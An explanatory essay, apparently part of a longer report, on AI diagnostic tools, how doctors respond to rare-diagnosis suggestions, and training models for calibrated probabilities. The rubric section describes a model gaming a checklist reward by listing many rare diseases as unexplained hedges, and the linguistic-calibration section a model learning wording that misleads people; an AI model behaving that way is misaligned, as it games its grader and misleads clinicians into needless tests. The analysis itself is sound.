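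The journalist Vivian Wang reports in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* that PANDA, an AI that looks for pancreatic cancer, had analyzed more than 180,000 CT scans at a Chinese hospital since November 2024. It flagged about 1,400, and doctors decided that about 300 needed follow-up. About two dozen patients had pancreatic cancer, 14 of them at an early stage. About 1 in 60 alerts therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, as did about 1 in 12 of the cases that doctors followed up.

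This is a good yield for such a deadly and uncommon cancer, and it depended on specialists who rejected more than three quarters of the alerts. Even so, the hospital didn't have enough staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, warned that hundreds of healthy people may have faced the fear of cancer and invasive tests. The hospital's Zhu Kelei said that AI had definitely saved the patients' lives, but there was no comparison group, so the figures can't show how many would have died without it. Some had symptoms such as bloating, and doctors might have found their tumors anyway.

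A less specific program would be much harder to use this way. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports a false-positive rate of about 19% for another program, REDMOD. On 180,000 scans, that would mean roughly 34,000 false alarms. REDMOD's researchers intend it for high-risk patients, but there is still no standard procedure for following up its alerts.

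An AI can also miss findings that radiologists see. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) examined 1,225 patients who had a routine CT scan and then, within 30 days, a scan specifically for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists had reported a definite or possible clot on 91 of the routine scans. The second scan confirmed 61 of these, and the AI had flagged 42 of the 61. The AI also flagged 7 of the 1,134 scans that radiologists had reported as negative, all of which the researchers counted as false positives. The AI therefore added few false alarms, but the analysis includes no case in which it found a clot that a radiologist had missed.

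The best evidence that doctors act on unrequested AI findings comes from research on calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease that often appears on chest scans. In the *AI INFORM Trial* (2026), Huck, Blair and colleagues used AI to find calcium on existing scans of 660 patients, then notified the doctors of a randomly chosen half. After 12 months, 63% of patients whose doctors were notified had started or increased cholesterol-lowering treatment, compared with 19% of the others. About 17% of each group had noninvasive heart imaging, so notifying doctors did not noticeably increase this type of testing.

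Nine patients in the notification group died, compared with two in the other group. Only four of the nine deaths were cardiovascular, and with so few deaths the difference may be due to chance, but larger trials should check it. The company that makes the AI helped fund the trial. More treatment also doesn't guarantee better health. AlphaGalileo's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026) describes a trial in which using calcium scores instead of ordinary risk factors to decide who should get statins did not reduce major cardiovascular events, although there were too few events to rule out a benefit.

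Calcium is an unusually easy finding to act on, because doctors can prescribe a statin without another test. A possible tumor usually requires a scan or biopsy before treatment. Doctors elsewhere may also respond to calcium with more tests than the doctors in AI INFORM did. A planned trial listed by UCLA will measure clinic visits, referrals and heart tests after patients and their doctors receive notices about calcium.

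### The case for reporting unexpected findings

Hospitals already fail to follow up many findings that matter. *Diagnosis of cancer in the Emergency Department* cites a study of 480 patients with incidental findings in which only 27% of discharge summaries mentioned the finding, an in-hospital investigation or a referral. Doctors referred only half of the suspected cancers for follow-up. Software that detects such findings and tracks whether anyone has acted on them could prevent some late diagnoses without ordering new scans.

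Unexpected findings can also shorten the search for a rare disease. Suppose the woman with the spells had a CT scan two years ago after a car accident, and an AI now finds an adrenal mass on it. As in the earlier table, the mass would raise her probability of pheochromocytoma from 1% to about 29%, compared with about 4% for someone with a mass but no symptoms. An alert that combines the mass with her symptoms could therefore help her doctor much more than one that reports only the mass.

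There is less reason to report a finding that has no clear next step or treatment. A harmless cyst may need no alert, while a treatable tumor may justify a phone call. Patients may disagree with doctors about which findings to report. In the survey for the genetics statement, patients and their representatives generally wanted laboratories to report uncertain variants in more situations than clinicians did.

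### Whether a negative result reassures patients

Doctors often order tests for unlikely diseases to reassure patients. *Reassurance after diagnostic testing with a low pretest probability of serious disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) reviewed 14 randomized trials with 3,828 patients. According to TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance*, "low" meant a probability of about 0.5% to 3%, which includes the woman's 1%.

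Testing had no clear effect on worry about illness (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.39), on general anxiety or on whether symptoms persisted. Only three trials measured worry, and the interval is wide enough to include a useful reduction in it. Eight of the 14 trials were about indigestion, and none took place in emergency departments, so the results may not apply to someone who has spent years looking for a diagnosis.

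When Rolfe and Burton excluded outlying trials, tests seemed to reduce later visits slightly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In many patients, diagnostic testing isn't reassuring after all* (2013), doctors would have to test 16 to 26 patients to avoid one visit, at an estimated cost of $4,000 to $16,000.

One reason for the weak effect may be that a negative result doesn't explain the symptoms. The woman would still have her spells after a negative blood test. A large panel of tests is a particularly poor way to reassure someone, because it often gives healthy people an abnormal result to worry about.

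Some patients find a doctor's attention more reassuring than a test. In *The doctors were more knowledgeable about what I had*, a study of European patients with respiratory infections, a minority said that a careful examination and explanation had been enough, though a test could add to the reassurance. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, cites research on back pain in which doctors had to give 17 patients structured education to prevent one later visit. In Rolfe and Burton's review, doctors had to test about 20 patients to prevent one. The patients had different conditions, so the figures don't show that education works better than testing, but education costs less and produces no false positives.

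## Ways to present a rare diagnosis, and what experiments show

The best time to prevent a cascade of tests is before the first one, when the physician reads the software's suggestion. A program that estimates a 1% chance of pheochromocytoma can list the diagnosis third, explain it in a paragraph or advise ordering a blood test. Researchers have compared several such formats, but they usually measured whether doctors reached the right diagnosis and rarely counted the tests ordered. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on clinicians working with language models preliminary and recommends interfaces that show uncertainty and help clinicians check the output.

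### A list of five diagnoses or one explained diagnosis

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. All the radiologists had to write down one diagnosis for each case.

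| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% in first place, 80% anywhere | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% (first answer) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

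Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 63% of the time if GPT-4's explanation was correct and 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing the reasoning helps doctors notice an error, while a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages them from considering others.

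That is plausible, but the radiologists with the list also got worse advice. GPT-4's list included the right disease as often as its step-by-step answers did, but put it first in only 65% of cases. A radiologist who copied the top answer would have scored 15 points lower with the list than with the step-by-step answers, regardless of the explanations. Counting a list as correct when the right disease appears anywhere on it hides this problem, because the doctor still has to pick out the right one.

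Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for the difference in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did best in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. They also compared the formats using only cases where GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were all right or all wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. Judging by the percentages, there were only about eight such cases, and GPT-4 was probably right in most of them, so they provide little evidence about which format protects doctors from errors.

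The figures of 63% and 80% also come from just seven cases. Some radiologists might have made the same mistakes without seeing the list, since a wrong answer that GPT-4 gives may also seem convincing to a person.

The study used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and a newer model would probably make fewer errors that radiologists could spot by reading its reasoning. The researchers left out cases they considered too difficult, including some very rare diagnoses, and did not measure which tests the radiologists would have recommended. Their scoring also gave no credit for keeping a dangerous disease in mind, which is the main reason to show a doctor a diagnosis with a 1% probability.

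Step-by-step reasoning toward one answer would usually leave out a 1% diagnosis or mention it only in passing. This format could help with a rare disease by showing the evidence. A paragraph that gives only the evidence for a pheochromocytoma could make it seem more likely than it is, so the software should also give the evidence against it. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so it is safer to cite findings that the doctor can check in the record.

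### Before or after the doctor has formed a view

Suggesting a disease early leaves the doctor time to ask about it. The AI can use more information if it waits, but by then the doctor may have settled on a diagnosis.

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 English family doctors each diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diseases right after reading the patient's background and main complaint. Another group saw a list only after giving a diagnosis, and that list excluded diseases their questions had already ruled out. Doctors were right 69% of the time with the early list, 65% with the late list and 63% with no list. Only the early list improved accuracy significantly compared with no list.

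The lists averaged 17 diseases, in random order, and the early group had to keep the list on screen for at least 20 seconds. Even so, Kostopoulou and colleagues detected no difference in how much information the doctors requested, including test results. But the right disease was always on the list, and in every case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. In ordinary practice, the common disease is usually the correct diagnosis, so a list would help less often and could mislead more often.

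Late suggestions did better than early ones in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practicing physicians worked through 16 written cases with the diagnosis generator Isabel. Half used it after reading only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the others used it after reading the full case.

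| | Early use | Late use |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses added per case after using Isabel | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| Lists with the right disease, before and after using Isabel | 12% and 19% | 21% and 30% |
| Lists with the right disease at the end of the case | 25% | 30% |

Participants who used Isabel early added about 33 diagnoses for each additional list that included the right disease, compared with about 10 for those who used it late. Each added diagnosis could prompt a test, so late use looks better for avoiding overtesting. However, the early group removed some of its additions after reading the rest of the case, and the researchers didn't ask which tests participants would order. No group revised its lists without Isabel, so a second look at the case may also explain some of the improvement.

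The two studies' results may differ because their scoring differed. The family doctors had to give one diagnosis, while the Canadian participants got credit if the right disease was anywhere on their list. A doctor who is convinced that a patient has panic attacks can add a tumor to a list without changing their mind. A late suggestion may therefore be enough to get a rare disease considered, but an early one may be needed to change the doctor's main diagnosis.

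*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 American physicians who used a customized GPT-4 either before or after writing their own answers. They scored 85% when they used the AI first, 82% when they used it second, and 75% on the answers they wrote before seeing the AI's. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The form asked for three next steps, so the scores don't measure whether the AI would have led physicians to order more tests.

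Everett and colleagues also told the model to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers influenced it anyway, as in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues. An instruction is not enough, so the software should generate its list before it receives the doctor's.

Another option is to show advice only to doctors who are unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, proposed this for radiology at a meeting described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In his group's study of 227 radiologists, AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Limiting advice to unsure doctors would reduce interruptions, but it would not help a doctor who never thought of the rare diagnosis and so feels sure of a common one.

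### Grouping diseases and suggesting questions

A single ranked list doesn't show whether a disease is included because it is likely or because it would be dangerous to miss. Listing likely diagnoses separately from serious but unlikely ones would make the reason clear.

*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) tested software with a related design. As soon as a doctor entered the patient's main complaint, the software listed possible diseases, grouped as common, uncommon or rare. Clicking on a disease opened a list of its symptoms and signs, so the easiest next step was to ask a question rather than order a test. The software reordered the diseases as the doctor entered the answers.

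The study had 34 London family doctors see 12 actors playing patients, six without the software and then six with it:

| | Without the software | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct main diagnosis | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Tests ordered per patient | 2.51 | 2.83 |
| Length of consultation | 13.7 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

The improvement in diagnosis was statistically significant, but the increases in tests and time were not. The 95% confidence interval for the change in tests was from about half a test fewer per patient to 1.2 more, so the study doesn't rule out an increase of almost 50%. Going by the averages, doctors ordered fewer than four extra tests for each additional correct diagnosis. That would be an excellent yield in a real clinic, but serious diseases were much more common among the actors' cases than among ordinary patients.

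The study tested early display, grouping and suggested questions together, so it can't show which helped. Grouping by frequency in the population can also mislead, because a rare disease may be likely in a particular patient. It would make more sense to group diseases by their probability in that patient and by how dangerous they are. Isabel already marks diseases that doctors shouldn't miss, but Sibbald and colleagues did not test whether the marks affect what doctors do.

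The heading matters too, because "must exclude" suggests that every disease below it needs a test, while "serious but unlikely" only explains why the diseases are listed. A short group is also safer than a long one, as in the earlier example with ten diseases. These recommendations are based on the arithmetic and the experiments on naming diseases, not on a direct comparison of headings.

### Showing the patient's probability

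Doctors take a stated probability into account, but only to a limited extent. In Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, 157 English family doctors read 20 descriptions of patients with possible bowel cancer. For each one, they estimated the patient's risk and said how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. They then saw a risk calculator's estimate, given as a number of patients out of 100, and could revise both answers.

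The doctors' first estimates were higher than the calculator's in 70% of responses. In 26% of responses, seeing the calculator's figure changed how inclined they were to refer, but it reversed the decision in only 3%. The share of decisions that fit England's 3% threshold for urgent referral rose from 63% to 68%.

Doctors were much more willing to adjust upward than downward. The odds that they changed their inclination to refer were almost three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One doctor wrote that a low estimate "doesn’t really influence" their answers but a high one does. This is a problem for rare diseases, where the estimate is usually low and is meant to prevent unnecessary tests. However, the doctors' own first estimates were slightly closer to the calculator's in the second session, so repeated exposure to accurate numbers may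 help.

In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 200 other family doctors. These doctors first rated the risk as negligible, low, medium or high, then saw it as both a percentage and a frequency. They moved away from referral 268 times and toward it 176 times. The share of decisions that fit the 3% threshold rose from 68.7% to 74.7%, largely because fewer doctors were unsure. When the researchers left out the unsure responses, the improvement was smaller (84.6% to 86.5%) and not statistically significant.

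Doctors who thought referral did patients more good were more likely to refer, and seeing the calculator's number did not significantly weaken this effect. Kostopoulou and colleagues also asked how many patients without cancer the doctors would accept referring to find one with it. The median answer was 33, which closely matches a 3% threshold, but 17% of doctors answered 90 or more, which implies a threshold of about 1% or lower.

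By those answers, a minority of doctors would investigate a 1% risk. The answers did not predict what doctors did in the written cases, so they are a poor measure of doctors' real thresholds. Still, the disagreement is a good reason for software to state its threshold as well as the probability.

General base rates may have less effect than a probability for the individual patient. *The Effect of Including Benchmark Prevalence Data of Common Imaging Findings* (Jarvik, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which 98 American clinics began receiving spine imaging reports with an added note at randomly assigned times. The note gave the frequency of common findings, such as bulging discs, among people without back pain. Among about 239,000 patients, it had no clear effect on the amount of spine-related care over the following year (−0.7%, 95% confidence interval −2.9% to 1.5%), although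 slightly fewer patients received an opioid prescription.

The note arrived after the scan and didn't give the probability that a finding explained this patient's pain. The cancer calculator gave doctors an estimate of how likely cancer was. But the cancer studies used written cases, and with a worried patient in the room, doctors might ignore a calculator as readily as they ignored the note.

### Recommending an action or describing a risk

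Earlier studies left open whether software causes more tests when it recommends them than when it only names diseases, but one experiment offers indirect evidence. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of emergency calls about men in a mental health crisis. They had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

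Some participants saw an AI recommendation to call the police, while others saw only that the AI had flagged a risk of violence. The researchers had biased one version of the AI to recommend calling the police, or to raise a flag, more often for Black and Muslim men.

| Change in the odds of calling the police (odds ratio, 95% confidence interval) | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased AI | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
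| Clinicians, unbiased AI | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Others, biased AI | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |
| Others, unbiased AI | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |

Recommendations strongly influenced people even when the AI was biased, while flags left them freer to disagree. Flags also reduced the influence of the unbiased AI's advice. If doctors respond to advice about tests in the same way, naming a pheochromocytoma without recommending a blood test would prevent some unnecessary tests, but some patients who need the test would not get it.

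Conditional advice could avoid part of this loss by recommending a test only if a particular finding is present. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of a disease, the testing threshold is 3.8%, and a question as informative as the earlier one about spells is available. A "yes" raises the probability to about 9%, and a "no" lowers it to about 0.4%. "Ask this question, and test if the answer is yes" is as specific as an ordinary recommendation but spares most patients the test. Adam and colleagues did not test conditional advice. The closest evidence is the fall in malaria testing in the Nigerian study, where the model's instructions included a rule of this kind.

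### Four ways to write the same 1% suggestion

Suppose a diagnosis generator correctly estimates that the woman with the spells has a 1% chance of having a pheochromocytoma. The shortest message gives her physician only the name:

> Consider pheochromocytoma.

The physician has to guess the probability, and the surveys suggest that the guess will be too high. A more cautious message can be worse:

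> Pheochromocytoma cannot be excluded. Recommend blood test and abdominal CT.

The hedge adds no information, and the recommendation may have more influence than the hedge. It also puts the scan and the blood test on the same footing, so the patient risks an incidental finding before anyone knows whether she needs a scan. Numbers solve the first problem (the figures for the other causes are invented):

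> Panic attacks 50%, migraine 30%, pheochromocytoma 1%, other causes 19%.

The physician now knows that the tumor is unlikely but not whether 1% is enough to justify a test. A fuller message answers that question:

> The most likely causes are panic attacks or migraine. Pheochromocytoma is serious but unlikely. About 10 in 1,000 patients like her have it, and 990 do not. This estimate already includes the findings below. Her headache, sweating and palpitations occur together in spells, with high blood pressure, which supports the diagnosis. The evidence against it is that common conditions cause similar spells far more often, and she has no known adrenal mass or family history of the tumor. A blood test is reasonable now because treatment is very effective, but the clinician should first ask whether she takes an antidepressant or other drug that can cause a false positive. A scan is appropriate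 only if the blood test is positive, which would raise the probability to about 15%.

The question about drugs is free to ask and can change what a positive result means. At the false-positive rate Knigge and colleagues found among patients taking such drugs, a positive result would raise the woman's probability to only about 4%. Her doctor might then change her medication and repeat the test before ordering a scan.

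The message recommends the blood test because her 1% is above the 0.4% threshold for a very effective treatment. For a disease with a threshold of 3.8%, the ending should hold back the first test as well:

> The first question to ask is the one that best separates this disease from the common causes. If the answer is yes, the probability rises to about 9% and a blood test is worthwhile. If the answer is no, it falls to about 0.4% and no test is needed unless new symptoms appear.

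The evidence for the different parts of the full message varies:

| Part of the message | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Probability as a frequency | Tested with family doctors on written cancer cases, with small improvements in referral decisions |
| Separate group for serious diseases | Inference; the study with actors grouped diseases by frequency and tested several features together |
| Findings for and against | Indirect; step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists, but it explained only one diagnosis |
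| A question before a test | Tested only as part of the software used with actors |
| A condition for the test | Inference from the threshold calculation and from the experiment on emergency calls |

The full message is also much longer than the others. If a program wrote one for each of ten diseases, the physician would have to read about a thousand words per patient and would probably start skipping messages. It makes sense to save the full message for diseases where the answer to a question or the result of a test could change the patient's care, and to put the other diseases in a list the physician can open.

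### A version for a patient reading alone

A patient using a chatbot at home can't order the blood test and may not know which findings matter. She needs to know what to do next and how soon:

> Your spells probably have a common cause, such as panic attacks or migraine. About 10 in 1,000 people with symptoms and blood pressure readings like yours have a rare tumor called a pheochromocytoma, and 990 do not. Surgery usually cures this tumor. Make an appointment with your doctor, even if you feel well between spells. Bring a list of your medicines and any blood pressure readings you took during a spell. Ask whether a blood test makes sense. You do not need a scan at this stage. Get emergency help if you faint, have chest pain that does not go away or have a sudden, severe headache.

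This version leaves the decision about testing to a doctor but gives the patient a specific question to ask. It also names the symptoms that need prompt attention, which patients in the malpractice claims had not always been told. In the emergency experiment, people without clinical training followed recommendations at least as readily as clinicians did, so if the AI tells a patient to get a scan, her doctor might find it hard to change her mind. But the participants were deciding about strangers, and people may respond differently to advice about their own health.

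Stating the number could increase demand for tests. Most people in the British survey wanted a test even at a 1% risk of cancer, and nobody has shown that adding "990 do not" or a clear next step would reduce that demand. But a patient who reads the tumor's name without the number may imagine a much higher probability.

The chatbot must also use the right base rate. If the woman types in her symptoms without any blood pressure readings, the chatbot has less reason to assume a clinic's base rate. With the general population's base rate, the same spells give a probability of about 0.5%, so the message should say 5 in 1,000.

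## Training a model to hedge accurately and to count the cost of tests

The full message about the woman with the spells helps her physician only if the 1% probability it gives is correct, and ordinary training does little to make a language model's probabilities accurate. Developers usually reward a model for naming the correct diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis gets the same score whether the model called it certain or unlikely. To make the model hedge accurately, developers have to score the probability it states as well as the diagnosis. They also have to make it account for the cost of the tests it orders if they want it to order tests sensibly.

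### How a scoring rule rewards the true probability

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability based on the actual outcome. The rule is proper if stating the true probability always gives the lowest expected penalty.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose the outcome counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. For a patient with a 1% chance of disease, the average penalty is 0.0198 for stating 1% but only 0.01 for stating 0%. A model trained with this rule would learn to state a 0% chance of every unlikely disease.

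The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, squares the distance, and this makes it proper. For the same patient, stating 1% now gives an average penalty of 0.0099, stating 0% gives 0.0100 and stating 5% gives 0.0115. The other common proper rule, the log score, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the true probability is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected extra penalties for the error are:

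*extra Brier penalty = (q − p)²*

*extra log penalty = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))*

| True probability | Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |

The Brier score penalizes saying 5% when the truth is 1% as much as saying 54% when the truth is 50%, while the log score penalizes the first error about eight times as much as the second. The log score is closer to what matters to the patient here, because a doctor will rarely act differently at 54% than at 50%, but the step from 1% to 5% crosses the 3.8% testing threshold from the earlier example.

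Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, explains the difference by showing that a proper scoring rule is equivalent to a weighted average over many possible decision thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 100% equally, so only 4% of its weight falls on thresholds below 4%. The log score gives a threshold near 1% about 25 times as much weight as one near 50%.

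### What this means for rare diseases

In the earlier example, the disease affected 0.1% of all patients and about 1% of those with the spells. Suppose one model gives every patient a 0.1% probability of having the disease, while a second gives 1% to patients with the spells and 0.04% to the rest. Only the second model's estimates help a doctor decide who should have the blood test, yet its average Brier score is just 0.5% better, while its average log score is 13% better. Training with the Brier score therefore rewards a model very little for learning which symptoms point to a rare disease.

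The log score's drawback is that one wrong label in the training data can outweigh thousands of correct ones. If a model gives a disease 0.1% and the patient has it, the penalty is 6.9, as much as the total for about 6,900 patients who were given 0.1% and did not have it. If the model had given that patient 0%, the penalty would be infinite, so developers have to set a minimum probability. That minimum should be well below the lowest testing threshold that matters. With a minimum of 1%, a model's estimate could not show a doctor that a disease is too unlikely to justify a test whose threshold is 0.4%.

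Either rule also rewards the probability that is correct among the training patients, who may not resemble a clinic's patients. If 10% of the training patients have the tumor and 0.1% of the clinic's patients do, the developer can weight each training patient with the tumor by 0.01 and each of the others by 1.11, so that the model learns from patients in the clinic's proportions. This weighting has the same limits as correcting the estimate afterward.

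Missed diagnoses are harder to correct for, because a patient whose tumor nobody found is recorded as not having one. In the Mayo Clinic autopsy series, doctors had missed 75% of the tumors. If the training records missed the same share, the model would learn to state 0.25% for patients whose true probability is 1%, which is below even the 0.4% threshold. More training with a proper scoring rule would only make the model better at predicting what doctors had recorded.

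### Reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added calibration to the score, a method they call RLCR. The model reasons about a question, then gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. The program marks the answer as correct (1) or incorrect (0) and subtracts a Brier penalty:

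*reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²*

A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. If the model states its true chance of being right, *p*, its expected reward is *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09, so the model still gets a higher expected reward by choosing the more likely answer.

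The combined reward works with a scoring rule whose penalties have an upper limit, such as the Brier score, but not with the log score. Under the log score, an answer with an honest 50% confidence would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn zero. By this calculation, the model would earn more by giving the absurd answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

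Damani and colleagues tested the method on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with their method, which lost almost no accuracy. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on questions that a model often answers correctly, not on possibilities with around a 1% chance of being true.

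In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), the model answers first, then states its confidence, and the reward applies to the confidence. Because the model can't improve its score by changing the answer, the log score is safe to use. But the model states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, so the nearest choices for the woman's tumor would be 0% and 10%. The scale would need to be much finer at the low end.

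Another successor, *ConfTuner* (2025), applies a version of the Brier score directly to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible confidence figures. This is simpler and avoids reinforcement learning, but it still has the Brier score's weakness with rare diseases.

These methods train a model's confidence in a single answer, usually one the model rates as likely. The woman's physician also needs an accurate probability for the third disease on the list. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several answers, each with its own confidence, and tests it on medical diagnosis, among other tasks. A developer could also ask a model for the probability of one named disease at a time, in patients with and without it, and apply the log score to every reply. This would train the model on low probabilities, but it would take many thousands of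 patients to include enough cases of a rare disease.

A model can also learn to hedge everything. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by calibration error alone might pick one that ignores the patient's symptoms and always states the base rate. The full Brier or log score penalizes such a model, but for a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, the Brier penalty is only the 0.5% difference calculated above.

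### Teaching a model to choose its words

Training can also account for how readers interpret the text. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model write a paragraph that included statements of confidence. A second model, standing in for the reader, used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The first model's reward depended on how well those probabilities scored under a proper scoring rule. If "unlikely" led the simulated reader to assume 18% when the true probability was 1%, the first model would earn a lower reward and should learn to choose other words or give a number.

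This reward suits diagnosis because it measures what the reader concludes. But the simulated reader has to interpret words as physicians do. Language models interpret phrases like "unlikely" as meaning higher probabilities than people do, so a model could learn wording that gives its simulated reader the right probability but misleads a person. Developers would need to check the wording with clinicians and patients, who also interpret it differently from each other.

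*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) treats each phrase expressing certainty as a range of probabilities. It compares the phrases in radiology reports with how often the findings proved correct, then works out which phrases should replace those a radiologist overuses. The same method could adjust a model's choice of phrases without retraining the model.

For a disease with a probability of 1%, giving the number is simpler than choosing words to convey it. Software can insert the estimated probability into a fixed sentence, such as "about 10 in 1,000 patients like her have it", and let the model write only the explanation. The stated probability will then match the estimate, though the sentence will present a wrong estimate as clearly as a right one.

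### Checklists as a reward

Developers can also train a model with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, worth from −10 to 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total.

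About a fifth of the conversations (1,071) are about responding under uncertainty. They include cases where the model could reduce the uncertainty by asking for more information, cases where it could not, and cases where there was little uncertainty. The last group matters for training because a model that adds a warning to every answer should lose points there.

Checklists like those HealthBench uses to test models can also serve as a reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions. That model did better on HealthBench than one trained with a single overall rating for each answer.

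A rubric for the woman's case might give 8 points for saying that a common cause is more likely, 6 for naming pheochromocytoma, 6 for calling it unlikely and 5 for asking about her medicines, and deduct 8 for recommending an immediate scan. The full message from the previous section would earn all 25 points. So would an answer that added 20 other rare diseases and described each as unlikely but impossible to exclude, because no criterion penalizes the additions. A model that can't predict which dangerous disease the physicians put in the rubric can earn the points most reliably by naming them all. Deducting points for each disease or test without a stated reason would help, if the grader checks the reasons and doesn't reward length.

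Even a careful rubric can't establish that a probability is right. An answer that describes the tumor as "unlikely" would earn the 6 points whether the true probability was 5% or 0.01%. Calibration can be measured only across many patients, and a rubric grades one conversation at a time. Training therefore works better with both a scoring rule to grade the number and a rubric to grade the explanation, the question to ask and the advice.

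### Choosing the most informative test

An agent with accurate probabilities still has to choose what to do next. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* presents ACTMED, a method that simulates each test's possible results and compares tests by their expected information gain, or how far each is likely to move the probability estimate. The size of that move is calculated with the same formula as the extra log penalty, with the new probability as *p* and the old one as *q*.

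For the woman's blood test, a positive result would raise her probability from 1% to about 15%, a gain of 0.29. A negative result would lower it to about 0.1%, a gain of only 0.007. Only about 6% of tests are positive, so the expected gain is 0.023. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, the same test would have an expected gain of 0.43, almost 19 times as much.

The test with the larger gain could still be useless. Suppose the patient with a 50% chance of disease could be treated safely, and a doctor would treat anyone whose chance is above 5%. A positive result raises the probability to 95% and a negative one lowers it to 9.5%, so the doctor treats the patient either way. The woman's test moves the estimate much less, but with the better treatment from the earlier example, testing 1,000 patients like her gains about 5,500 days of healthy life. An agent should therefore estimate how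 much better the patient is likely to fare with the result than without it. Decision theorists call this the value of information, and it is zero for a test that can't change what anyone does.

ACTMED can account for cost by dividing a test's expected gain by the logarithm of its cost. This understates the difference between expensive and cheap tests. The logarithm of 10,000 is only twice the logarithm of 100, so a $10,000 test needs to be only twice as informative as a $100 test to score equally well. The experiments didn't test this formula, because they gave every test the same cost.

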